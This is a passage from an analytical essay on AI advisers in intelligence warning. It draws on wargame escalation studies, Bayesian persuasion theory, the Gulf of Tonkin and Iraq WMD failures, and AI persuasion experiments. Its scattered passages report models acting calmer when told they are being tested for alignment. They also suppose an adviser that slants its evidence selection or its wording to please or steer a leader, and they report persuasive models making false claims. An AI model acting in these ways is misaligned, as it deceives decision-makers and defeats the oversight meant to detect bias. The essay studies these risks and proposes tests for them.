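When the threat score rises from 31 to 68, the prime minister can ask for the photographs and confirm that the convoys in them are real. But she will not see that the list of indicators left out reassuring signs, such as the neighbour's generals keeping their holiday bookings, and that nobody collected evidence of them. To find the fault, she or her staff would need the whole list, including the signs that did not appear, how many times the service looked for each sign, and the ratio the adviser gave it.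 With only the score, she would probably catch almost none of these errors.

Her response can then trigger indicators on the list. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a short commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, points out that sensible precautions can change the situation that leaders are trying to interpret. If the small state sends troops to the border, the neighbour may send more of its own, and the adviser will score the neighbour's additional troops.

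### Whether language models lean towards force

A language model might also lean towards alarm whatever list of indicators it uses. Researchers have mostly tested how readily models choose force when they play a national leader, which is slightly different.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran invented nations. All five showed some initial escalation. It was often sudden, followed no reliable pattern, and in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. These models are now out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study with similar results for twelve newer models.

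In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule simulating accidents escalated its chosen action. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

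The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, which gave the models an incentive to escalate that a real leader might not have. Twenty-one games are also too few for firm comparisons between models.

The models' forecasts in Payne's study are more useful for judging advisers than their choices are, because forecasting an opponent is part of threat assessment. On a ladder of actions that ran up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's forecasts were on average 43 points too mild, Gemini's were 55 points too severe, and Claude's were off by only 6. In a warning service, GPT-5.2's error would tend to produce misses and Gemini's false alarms. On this evidence, language models don't share a tendency to inflate threats, so a service would have to measure the bias of the model it uses.

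One objection to all these games is that the models play leaders rather than advisers. Payne himself writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". A model that plays a ruthless president may still give a real president a fair account of the evidence.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an adviser's job by asking eight models to recommend a course of action to a state. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the models gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Nearly all of these recommended threats, and recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers.

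The models' advice was unstable. When the researchers put the same escalation question to a model five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks once would not know that the next answer might differ, but she could easily check by asking again.

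Three of the eight models made nuclear recommendations more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points. If one system both assesses the threat and suggests what to do, an inflated assessment could make its recommendation more forceful.

The country mattered more, with nuclear recommendations averaging 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested judgement more directly, with 5,600 pairs of prompts that described legally equivalent acts by different countries. All seven models treated countries in tension or active conflict more unevenly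 than fictional or uncontested ones, although refusals to answer account for part of the difference. In a warning service, a model with this bias could give the same convoy a different likelihood ratio depending on which country it belongs to.

None of this shows that models are more alarmist than the people they would assist, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They do cite Lamparth and colleagues' study of a US–China wargame, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

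A service that tests its own AI adviser also has to be careful how it words the test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and the ratings of all 20 models dropped. The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. Chupilkin does not conclude that they were deceiving anyone, and few real tests are so blunt about their purpose. But a service that tells a model its values are being tested may approve an adviser that seems calmer than it will be when analysts use it in a crisis.

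## How a selection of true evidence can mislead

An AI adviser that doesn't favour force can still mislead a prime minister by leaving things out, even if everything it tells her is true. Suppose the small state's service holds ten reports on the neighbour's army, and she initially puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent. Four of the reports describe things that are three times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, such as new fuel depots. The other six describe things half as likely before an attack as during an exercise, such as officers going on leave. If the reports are independent evidence, the four alarming ones alone turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance of attack. All ten together give a chance of about 12 per cent.

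If the morning brief contains only four of the ten reports, the prime minister can send an officer to check them. He will find that the depots exist, the dates are right and the sources are good. The brief still misleads because it omits the other six reports, and checking the four more carefully will not reveal them.

Selective presentation means passing on true evidence that favours one conclusion and leaving out the rest. A reader who knows that her adviser is biased towards alarm can give its briefs less weight, and economists have worked out how far that protects her.

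### Persuading a reader who knows the adviser's aim

Under some conditions, reasoning rationally about an adviser's messages protects a prime minister completely. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2023) describes a sender who always wants the same action and can say anything at no cost. An adviser that always wanted a military response would announce an attack every day, so a rational prime minister would learn nothing from its announcements and ignore them. Little also sets out a more general limit, which is that a rational reader's belief, averaged over all the messages she might receive, must equal the belief she started with. If she expected tomorrow's brief to leave her more worried on average, she should already be more worried.

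However, that limit applies to her average belief, and the adviser cares about what she does. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how much an adviser can still influence decisions. In their example, a judge initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if that chance reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor, who always wants a conviction, chooses which witnesses to question and which tests to run, but must by law report every result honestly. With the best choice of investigation, he gets convictions in 60 per cent of cases, although the judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to convict.

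The same numbers fit a warning. The prime minister thinks an attack 30 per cent likely and will mobilise at 50 per cent. Her adviser wants her to mobilise. It always raises the alarm when an attack is coming, and it also does so in 3 of every 7 cases when none is. In 100 such crises, the results are:

| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser raises the alarm | 30 | 30 | 60 |
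| Adviser does not | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

By Bayes' rule, the chance of attack once she hears an alarm is

(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50 per cent.

She therefore mobilises 60 times in 100. (At exactly 50 per cent she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the adviser prefers. With slightly fewer false alarms, she would prefer to mobilise.) When she hears no alarm, she knows that no attack is coming. She interprets every alarm correctly, and her estimate of the chance of an attack still averages 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0, or 30 per cent, as Little's limit requires.

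The adviser cannot raise the alarm more often than this and still get her to act. If it raised the alarm in 4 of 7 peaceful cases, only 30 alarms in 70 would be true, so she would put the chance of attack at 43 per cent and never act. In general, if her starting belief is p and she acts at a threshold t, the adviser can get her to act in at most a share p / t of cases.

A threshold of 50 per cent means that she regards a miss and a needless mobilisation as equally bad. With no adviser, she would never mobilise and would be wrong 30 times in 100, whenever an attack came. With this adviser she is also wrong 30 times in 100, but the errors are all needless mobilisations. She is therefore no better off, and the adviser has used its knowledge only for its own purpose. A fully informative adviser would have spared her both kinds of error.

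The prime minister may have good reason to act on thin evidence, but a low threshold also makes it easier for an adviser to alarm her needlessly. Suppose she fears missing an attack so much that she mobilises once she puts its probability at 2 per cent, and she starts at 1 per cent. Then p / t is one half, and an adviser could have her mobilise in half of all crises even though an attack comes in only one in a hundred.

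An adviser can use the same method to keep the decision-maker from mobilising. Suppose she thinks an attack is 60 per cent likely and will mobilise unless something changes her mind. Out of 100 such cases, the adviser can send a reassuring brief in all 40 peaceful ones and in 40 of the 60 where an attack is coming. A reassuring brief then lowers her estimate to 50 per cent, which is low enough to keep her from acting, so she fails to mobilise for 40 of the 60 attacks.

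The adviser can follow its rule without saying anything false, by choosing what to look for. Suppose that fuel convoys move before every attack and in 3 of 7 exercises. An adviser that orders photographs of the roads and honestly reports what they show will produce exactly the alarms in the table, provided it does not also photograph the places where field hospitals would stand. Those photographs would have separated most attacks from most exercises.

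### What changes if she does not know the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reader knows how the sender chose its evidence and that the sender cannot hide a result once it has one. They argue that these assumptions are realistic in some settings, such as drug trials, where researchers must register the design before they enrol a patient. Little, however, doubts that they hold in most of politics, and thinks that the lessons from such models about campaigns, partisan media and lobbying have been mainly technical.

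Later work loosens the second assumption. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who chooses which experiment's outcome to disclose can sometimes achieve the same result, even though the reader allows for that choice. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) identifies when the sender can fall short. The sender must do better under the original model than by disclosing everything, and the reader must be seriously unsure whether the sender could have run further experiments. The first condition holds for the alarmist adviser, which gets 60 mobilisations instead of 30. A prime minister who suspects that it ran other tests without disclosing them may therefore be harder to persuade.

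Her suspicion helps only if it is roughly right. Suppose she believes that the adviser raises a false alarm in 1 of 7 peaceful cases, when the true figure is 3 of 7. She expects 10 false alarms for every 30 true ones, so she reads each alarm as a 75 per cent chance of attack when the true chance is 50 per cent. Her mistake also removes the ceiling of 60 mobilisations, because the adviser could raise the alarm in all 100 crises and she would mobilise in every one as long as she kept her mistaken belief.

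Too much suspicion is also harmful. If the adviser is honest but the decision-maker thinks it raises false alarms in 6 of 7 peaceful cases, she takes an alarm to mean a 33 per cent chance of attack. She then ignores 30 correct warnings.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. A trained model is closer to that sender than a lobbyist is in one respect, because the same model handles every file until the service replaces it. But the model's rule for selecting evidence came from training and nobody wrote it down. The developer may know it only roughly, and the prime minister is likely to know less.

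### Why hiding evidence can backfire

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a more hopeful result in 1981. In their analysis, a sender who cannot lie but can withhold information ends up revealing everything. *Silence is Safest* (2018), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, sets out the reasoning for companies. The company with the best news discloses it. Investors then infer that any silent company does not have the best news, so the company with the second-best news discloses too, and so on.

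Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 show their grades, an employer will assume that a student who doesn't has an average of about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the employer will assume an average of 2.45 for the rest, so students just above 2.45 show their grades too. The process continues until only the worst student has no reason to show a grade.

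A prime minister could use the same logic on an adviser biased towards mobilisation. She tells it that if it shows her no photographs of the neighbour's barracks, she will assume the barracks are full of soldiers at rest. Any less reassuring photograph then strengthens the case for mobilising, so the adviser will show it to her. She does not have to trust the adviser, but she must be able to verify what it shows her, and she must know the direction of its bias and that it has the photographs.

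The argument weakens if disclosure has a drawback for the sender. Smith describes models in which a company discloses news only when it is good enough to outweigh the cost of disclosure. Sharing intelligence also has drawbacks, since a report may expose its source, and each item takes up some of a leader's limited reading time. Suppose a piece of evidence could put her estimate of the chance of an attack anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely, and showing it is as bad for the adviser as a ten-point drop in her estimate. Smith's condition then implies that the adviser will withhold anything that would put her estimate below 20 per cent.

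The hardest condition to meet is that she knows what information the adviser has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back news that would move their company's share price. In his model, as Smith explains it, some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so investors who hear nothing cannot tell them from managers with bad news. Because the managers with no news are average, they raise investors' opinion of all the silent managers, and a manager with bad news can hide among them.

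The effect is easy to calculate for the prime minister. Let u be the chance that the adviser has no photographs, perhaps because of cloud. If it has some, they are again equally likely to put her estimate anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. An adviser that wants her as worried as possible will hide any photographs that would put her below some level T. When she sees none, she averages over the two explanations:

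T = [u × ½ + (1 − u) × T × T/2] / [u + (1 − u) × T].

The first term covers the days when the adviser has no evidence, which leave her estimate at one half. The second covers the days when it is withholding evidence, which would on average put her estimate at T/2. Solving the equation for T gives T = √u / (1 + √u).

| Chance that the adviser has no photographs | The adviser hides photographs that would put her below |
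|---|---|
| 0 | nothing hidden |
| 1% | 9% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 41% |

Even a 1 per cent chance of cloud lets the adviser hide the most reassuring 9 per cent of photographs. If the chance of cloud is 25 per cent, the adviser can withhold a photograph that would have cut the decision-maker's estimate to 5 per cent, leaving it at 33 per cent. Her estimates are still right on average, but her estimate that morning is far too high.

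Leaders are nearly always in this position with intelligence. The prime minister does not know which satellite passes were blocked by cloud, which ciphers her codebreakers can read, or whether an agent has missed a meeting, and secrecy rules may stop her officials from telling one another. Smith shows that if the possible news follows a bell curve, the share that managers disclose depends only on how often they have news. Greater uncertainty about the neighbour would therefore not make the adviser more forthcoming. But if the service's system logs everything it receives, the service can at least bring u close to zero for evidence that has already arrived.

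Real managers disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith suggests this is because some want a reputation for openness and others fear lawsuits. A human analyst has similar reasons to mention awkward evidence, since she may have to explain leaving it out to an inquiry. It isn't obvious that training gives an AI adviser such reasons.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, which had not happened. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress passed the resolution that he used to expand the Vietnam War.

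The National Security Agency (NSA) based its official account of the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incidents on 15 published reports of intercepted messages. Its historian Robert Hanyok, in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, found 122 relevant reports. They show that on the night of 4 August the North Vietnamese navy was mostly salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

The first warning that evening came from a Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam. It had intercepted part of an order telling boats to prepare for military operations. The order named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase for "military operations" could also mean a long journey. The Marines inferred that the boats would attack the destroyers. A Navy station in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refuelling, but sent its version at a lower priority, and it came out about two hours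 after the shooting stopped. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that one of the supposed attackers was about to be towed.

In the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964, two US destroyers fired at radar contacts that came and went. Pilots overhead saw the ships' wakes but no boats, and within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, reported his doubts. Then Washington received an NSA translation of a message in which a North Vietnamese naval authority appeared to report losing two ships in battle. NSA historian Robert Hanyok later found that the agency had combined two separate messages, and that its translation had "two ships" where the Navy station had written "two comrades". The message was also sent too early to be a report on the battle, which had barely begun. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence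 that an attack had taken place, and two of them came from this translation.

On 2 August, the Americans had heard orders and position reports passing between the shore and the attacking boats, but on the 4th they heard none. On 6 August, they intercepted a North Vietnamese summary of recent combat that covered the 2nd and the 5th but did not mention the night of the 4th. Hanyok writes that no evaluation of the incidents ever used the summary.

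According to Hanyok, NSA left nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercept material out of the summaries it issued after the incident and out of its final report in October, so officials received only what supported the claim of an attack. The October report, a chronology of events, used six of the 59 relevant products that Hanyok identified from 3 to 6 August. NSA described this selection as "representative" in the report's introduction. By Hanyok's reading, those six were the only ones of the 59 that could suggest aggressive intent. A random draw of six from the 59 would produce that set about once in 45 million tries.

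The omissions behind the 90 per cent figure did less to bring about the air strikes than the mistaken warning and the mistaken translation did. The order to strike went out before NSA issued its first summary, and the chronology at first went to only ten recipients, all inside the codebreaking community. The summaries also had faults other than selection. One gave the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy" as proof of a battle. The original was an instruction about what a boat should do when it met the enemy, and a reader with the original could have caught the change.

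The omissions later affected the people who were supposed to check the evidence. The intercept material given to the Senate committees that investigated in 1968 and 1975 came from the chronology. Many senators remained sceptical, and in August 1964 McNamara had complained that one of the summaries was insufficient for his purposes. His complaint led NSA to notice a gap in its intercepts from the period before the supposed attack and to ask its stations for more. These readers could tell that the case was thin, but they could not see the 53 reports that contradicted it or pointed elsewhere.

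Hanyok does not think anyone plotted to deceive the president. The staff who handled the reports denied bending to political pressure, and he found no evidence that they had. Long shifts and inexperienced linguists might explain the first night's errors, but the selection continued into October. He concludes that the staff believed the attack had happened, explained away whatever did not fit, and deliberately skewed what they issued to support the Navy's account. An AI adviser that has learned to agree with the office it advises could select evidence in the same way, with no more intent to deceive than the staff had.

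NSA's director of policy, Louis Giles, disputed much of this in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that NSA had withheld or skewed anything. He said that the agency sent all its intercept reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others as they came in, that the doubt about "comrades" reached Johnson, and that the chronology was for internal historical use. He also argued that the strikes rested mainly on what sailors had seen, and quoted McNamara as telling the Senate that the intercepts were not the deciding factor.

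In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, Hanyok (2006) pointed out that those words were a senator's and that McNamara had merely agreed with them. He also cited a memorandum of 31 August 1964 requesting the joint review by NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that produced the chronology. His best evidence on the decision to strike is a telephone transcript. The Pacific commander, Admiral Ulysses Sharp, had been waiting for proof of an attack, and he told Washington that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far". The transcript is stronger evidence than testimony from four years later. Giles's point about distribution may still be partly right, because an agency can send out every report and also write a slanted summary of them. The summary's influence then depends on whether anyone reads the reports.

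### The same fault in an AI summary

An AI adviser that summarises tens of thousands of items in half a page has to leave out nearly all of them, so the share it omits is a poor measure of slant. NSA's chronology would have been fair with six reports if most of them had been about salvage. A service should instead compare the mix of evidence in the file with the mix in the summary. In the example of the ten reports, 40 per cent of the file was alarming, compared with 100 per cent of the brief.

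That brief would pass a test that checks each sentence of a summary against its source. The test is better at catching overstatement, which often comes from small changes in wording. At Phu Bai, an order that named no target became a warning of action "possibly" against the destroyers. Captain Herrick then passed it on as information that a torpedo-boat attack was imminent. Anyone who compared his message with the intercept would have seen the difference.

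A reader who has only the brief can do much less. An honest adviser whose file holds four alarming reports and a slanted adviser who picks four alarming reports from a file of ten could write an identical half page. However skilled or attentive the prime minister is, she could not tell from the text which adviser she had. Her chance of catching this kind of error depends on what she happens to know from other sources.

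McNamara was bothered by how thin the evidence was, but she may not have even that warning sign. The NSA had few intercepts that suggested an attack, and the gaps were visible. Suppose the small state's adviser sorts 20,000 items a week and 5 per cent of them look alarming on their own. It then has 1,000 alarming items to choose from, enough to fill an analyst's reading list of 200 five times over. The list would look thorough, and its items could come from many sources.

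The service can run an AI adviser on the same file as often as it likes, whereas the investigators of 1964 could not have NSA's analysts assess the same night afresh. Testers could put one strongly reassuring report into each of 100 alarming files, and one strongly alarming report into each of 100 reassuring files. If the adviser's summaries include 90 of the added alarming reports but only 60 of the reassuring ones, the adviser is biased towards alarm.

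They would also need to vary what the adviser knows about the office's opinion, to check whether it merely agrees with its readers. They could run each file twice, once with a note that the analysts expect an attack and once with a note that they expect an exercise, and see whether the evidence it selects changes. Like other tests, this one may mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. It also covers only evidence already in the file, so it would not reveal that the adviser had pointed the satellites at the roads and away from the hospitals.

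## How wording and persuasion change a decision-maker's judgement

The small state's prime minister may decide differently depending on how the AI adviser describes the possible outcomes, which words it uses for the odds, and how well it argues for a conclusion. This may happen even if the adviser's half page leaves out nothing that matters, reflects the mix of evidence in the file, and matches its sources in every sentence.

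### The same odds as a gain or a loss

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes against it. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the first. Another group faced the same choice described in deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 per cent chose the first.

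Both groups were choosing between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble that saves 200 on average. People tend to avoid risk when they see the outcomes as gains and to accept it when they see them as losses. The share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points, so the wording would presumably have changed the choice of at least half the people in either group. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in choices about money, including some with real money at stake.

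A warning can lead to the same kind of choice. Suppose an attack looks likely and the small state has six border towns. If the army withdraws to the river, it will certainly hold two. If it stands at the border, it has a one-third chance of holding all six and a two-thirds chance of losing them all. Withdrawal looks better when the adviser writes "withdrawal saves two towns" than when it writes "withdrawal gives up four".

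The prime minister can resist framing more easily than selective presentation, because framing leaves all the numbers in front of her. If withdrawal gives up four towns out of six, she can work out that it saves two. Judging by the experiment, most readers don't do this unprompted, but the service can make its adviser print both versions side by side. Framing is harder to correct when the brief contains no numbers. "The exercise is probably harmless" and "we cannot rule out an attack" may describe the same evidence, but she cannot use arithmetic to get from one to the other.

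### What a "serious possibility" means

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had supervised the text, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days after it appeared what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

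Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. This misunderstanding within the board disturbed him more than its failure to communicate with its readers. The board had been issuing such estimates for five months.

A prime minister who will call up her reserves at a probability of 50 per cent would do so on the highest of those readings but not on the lowest. She could not tell from the phrase that its writers disagreed.

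Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, proposed a fixed vocabulary:

| Phrase | Chance that it happens | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 either way |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 either way |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 either way |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 either way |

They reserved "possible" for events whose odds the analysts could not estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. They thought that writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general sense, and they liked phrases such as "may well". Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his associates. The poets' one strong point, he admitted, was that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer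 chooses the word.

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that showed general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

An AI adviser may have a reason to prefer vaguer expressions of probability. "A serious possibility" looks right whether or not the attack comes, so an adviser that learned in training to satisfy its readers might write that way. It could also learn how each reader reacts. If the prime minister acts on "likely" but not on "a serious possibility", the adviser can change her decision by changing the phrase, and a fact-checker would find no error. Printing a numerical probability beside every such phrase removes most of this freedom. The number may still be wrong, but an official can ask how it was reached.

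### Iraq's supposed weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had resumed making chemical weapons, and had both biological weapons and mobile factories to make more. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found that nearly all of this was wrong. In 2005, a presidential commission blamed the failure mostly on poor collection and analysis, but it also criticised how the agencies had presented their judgements to leaders.

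Analysts' language about Iraq's biological weapons became more certain over several years, largely on the basis of one man's reporting. They first wrote that Iraq could have such weapons. In December 2000, they wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but cautioned that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, they judged that production was continuing. A year later, they had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed the weapons.

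An Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, was questioned by a foreign intelligence service that passed on what he said but would not let American officers interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports about mobile factories. The branch that handled them saw itself as a conduit and left it to analysts to decide whether he was telling the truth. The analysts could check only whether his story was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they knew. His story met all three tests and also fitted what they already believed about Iraq.

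After that, analysts explained away evidence that did not fit. When satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. An American official who met him in 2000 thought he had a hangover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In April 2002, a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

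In the estimate, the analysts attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three, each with a single report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report, so analysts kept using it. They also described Curveball as "credible". They apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

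Each morning the president also received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles under headlines. The commission saw only a limited selection of these articles, but judged them more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate, although both drew on much the same intelligence. Some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them, and the articles often gave no hint of how uncertain a judgement was. The estimate misled readers through its length. It ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, which suggested that there was plenty of evidence and encouraged readers to rely on the key judgements at the front, which had fewer caveats.

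The Daily Brief also made a few sources look like many, because each new article on a subject seemed to confirm the earlier ones. Reports from the KGB's stations had been easy to double-count in the same way. If a leader thinks a claim 10 per cent likely and one source's account has a likelihood ratio of 3, she should raise her estimate to 25 per cent. If she reads five articles based on that account and counts each as separate evidence, she will raise it to 96 per cent.

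When a senior official asked a briefer a follow-up question, the answer typically went out as another article in the same format, so one official's interest could lead to a series of articles that made the subject seem more important to everyone else. An AI adviser that answers questions in seconds and copies the answers into other ministers' briefs would produce this effect much faster.

Some people inside the CIA doubted Curveball. A CIA division chief said that in the autumn of 2002 a representative of the foreign service told him over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would officially deny this. On 19 December, an officer from that division argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A specialist in Iraq's biological weapons replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The official who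 had called the meeting looked to her for answers on the case, and his summary played down the doubts. Seven weeks later, Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council.

The commission had no authority to investigate how leaders used the intelligence, so its work cannot show how far the tone of the Daily Brief influenced President Bush. Powell's case is clearer. He had staff and time, and he was trying to remove every dubious item from his speech, but nobody told him about the doubts, and the estimate did not show how much depended on one man. If analysts had had to state how many sources each claim had, he would have known which claim to ask about.

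### What makes an AI persuasive

AI models seem to win arguments with details, much as Curveball's defender did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side, on issues drawn from a set of 707. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in opinion between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

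Conversation worked better than text alone. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers then varied the models and their instructions:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
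| Using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts changes of mind (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

For the fourth change, a second model scored at least twelve possible replies at each turn and selected the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An intelligence service would be doing something similar if it trained its AI adviser on how convincing analysts found the adviser's drafts, though it might not think of this as training in persuasion.

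The models' claims tended to be less accurate in the more persuasive settings. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue from information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the settings they estimated to be the most persuasive, the models shifted opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. In the average setting, the models made fewer than six, 16 per cent of them inaccurate.

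The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. If 30 per cent of the claims in a conversation are false, someone who checks three at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding a false one. The same check would find nothing if a model made as many claims and all of them were true.

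In 2025 it was unclear whether models could be more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies with conflicting results and traced much of the disagreement to differences in context. One objection to earlier comparisons was that the human persuaders had little reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this with payments in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Some of their 1,242 participants took a quiz and earned money for correct answers. The others earned money by steering quiz takers towards an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer a separate group of quiz takers in the same way.

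When persuaders were assigned the right answer, quiz takers chose it 89 per cent of the time with Claude and 85 per cent with a human. The same skill would help a true warning convince a decision-maker. When persuaders were assigned a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 per cent of the time with Claude and 35 per cent with a human. Some would have got those questions wrong unaided, so the difference between those two figures is a better guide to Claude's advantage than the 46 per cent. That advantage shrank during the quiz, while the human persuaders stayed about as effective.

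*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models changed people's opinions more than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Two further coaching sessions, which included practice against the AI, did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In a later experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

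The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a debater. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Under the limit it made about 12. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

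An AI adviser has less scope to persuade a prime minister who reads half a page from it each morning than one who questions it in a chat window for a quarter of an hour. But because the briefing is so short, she is more exposed to a slanted selection of information.

### Whether officials are harder to persuade

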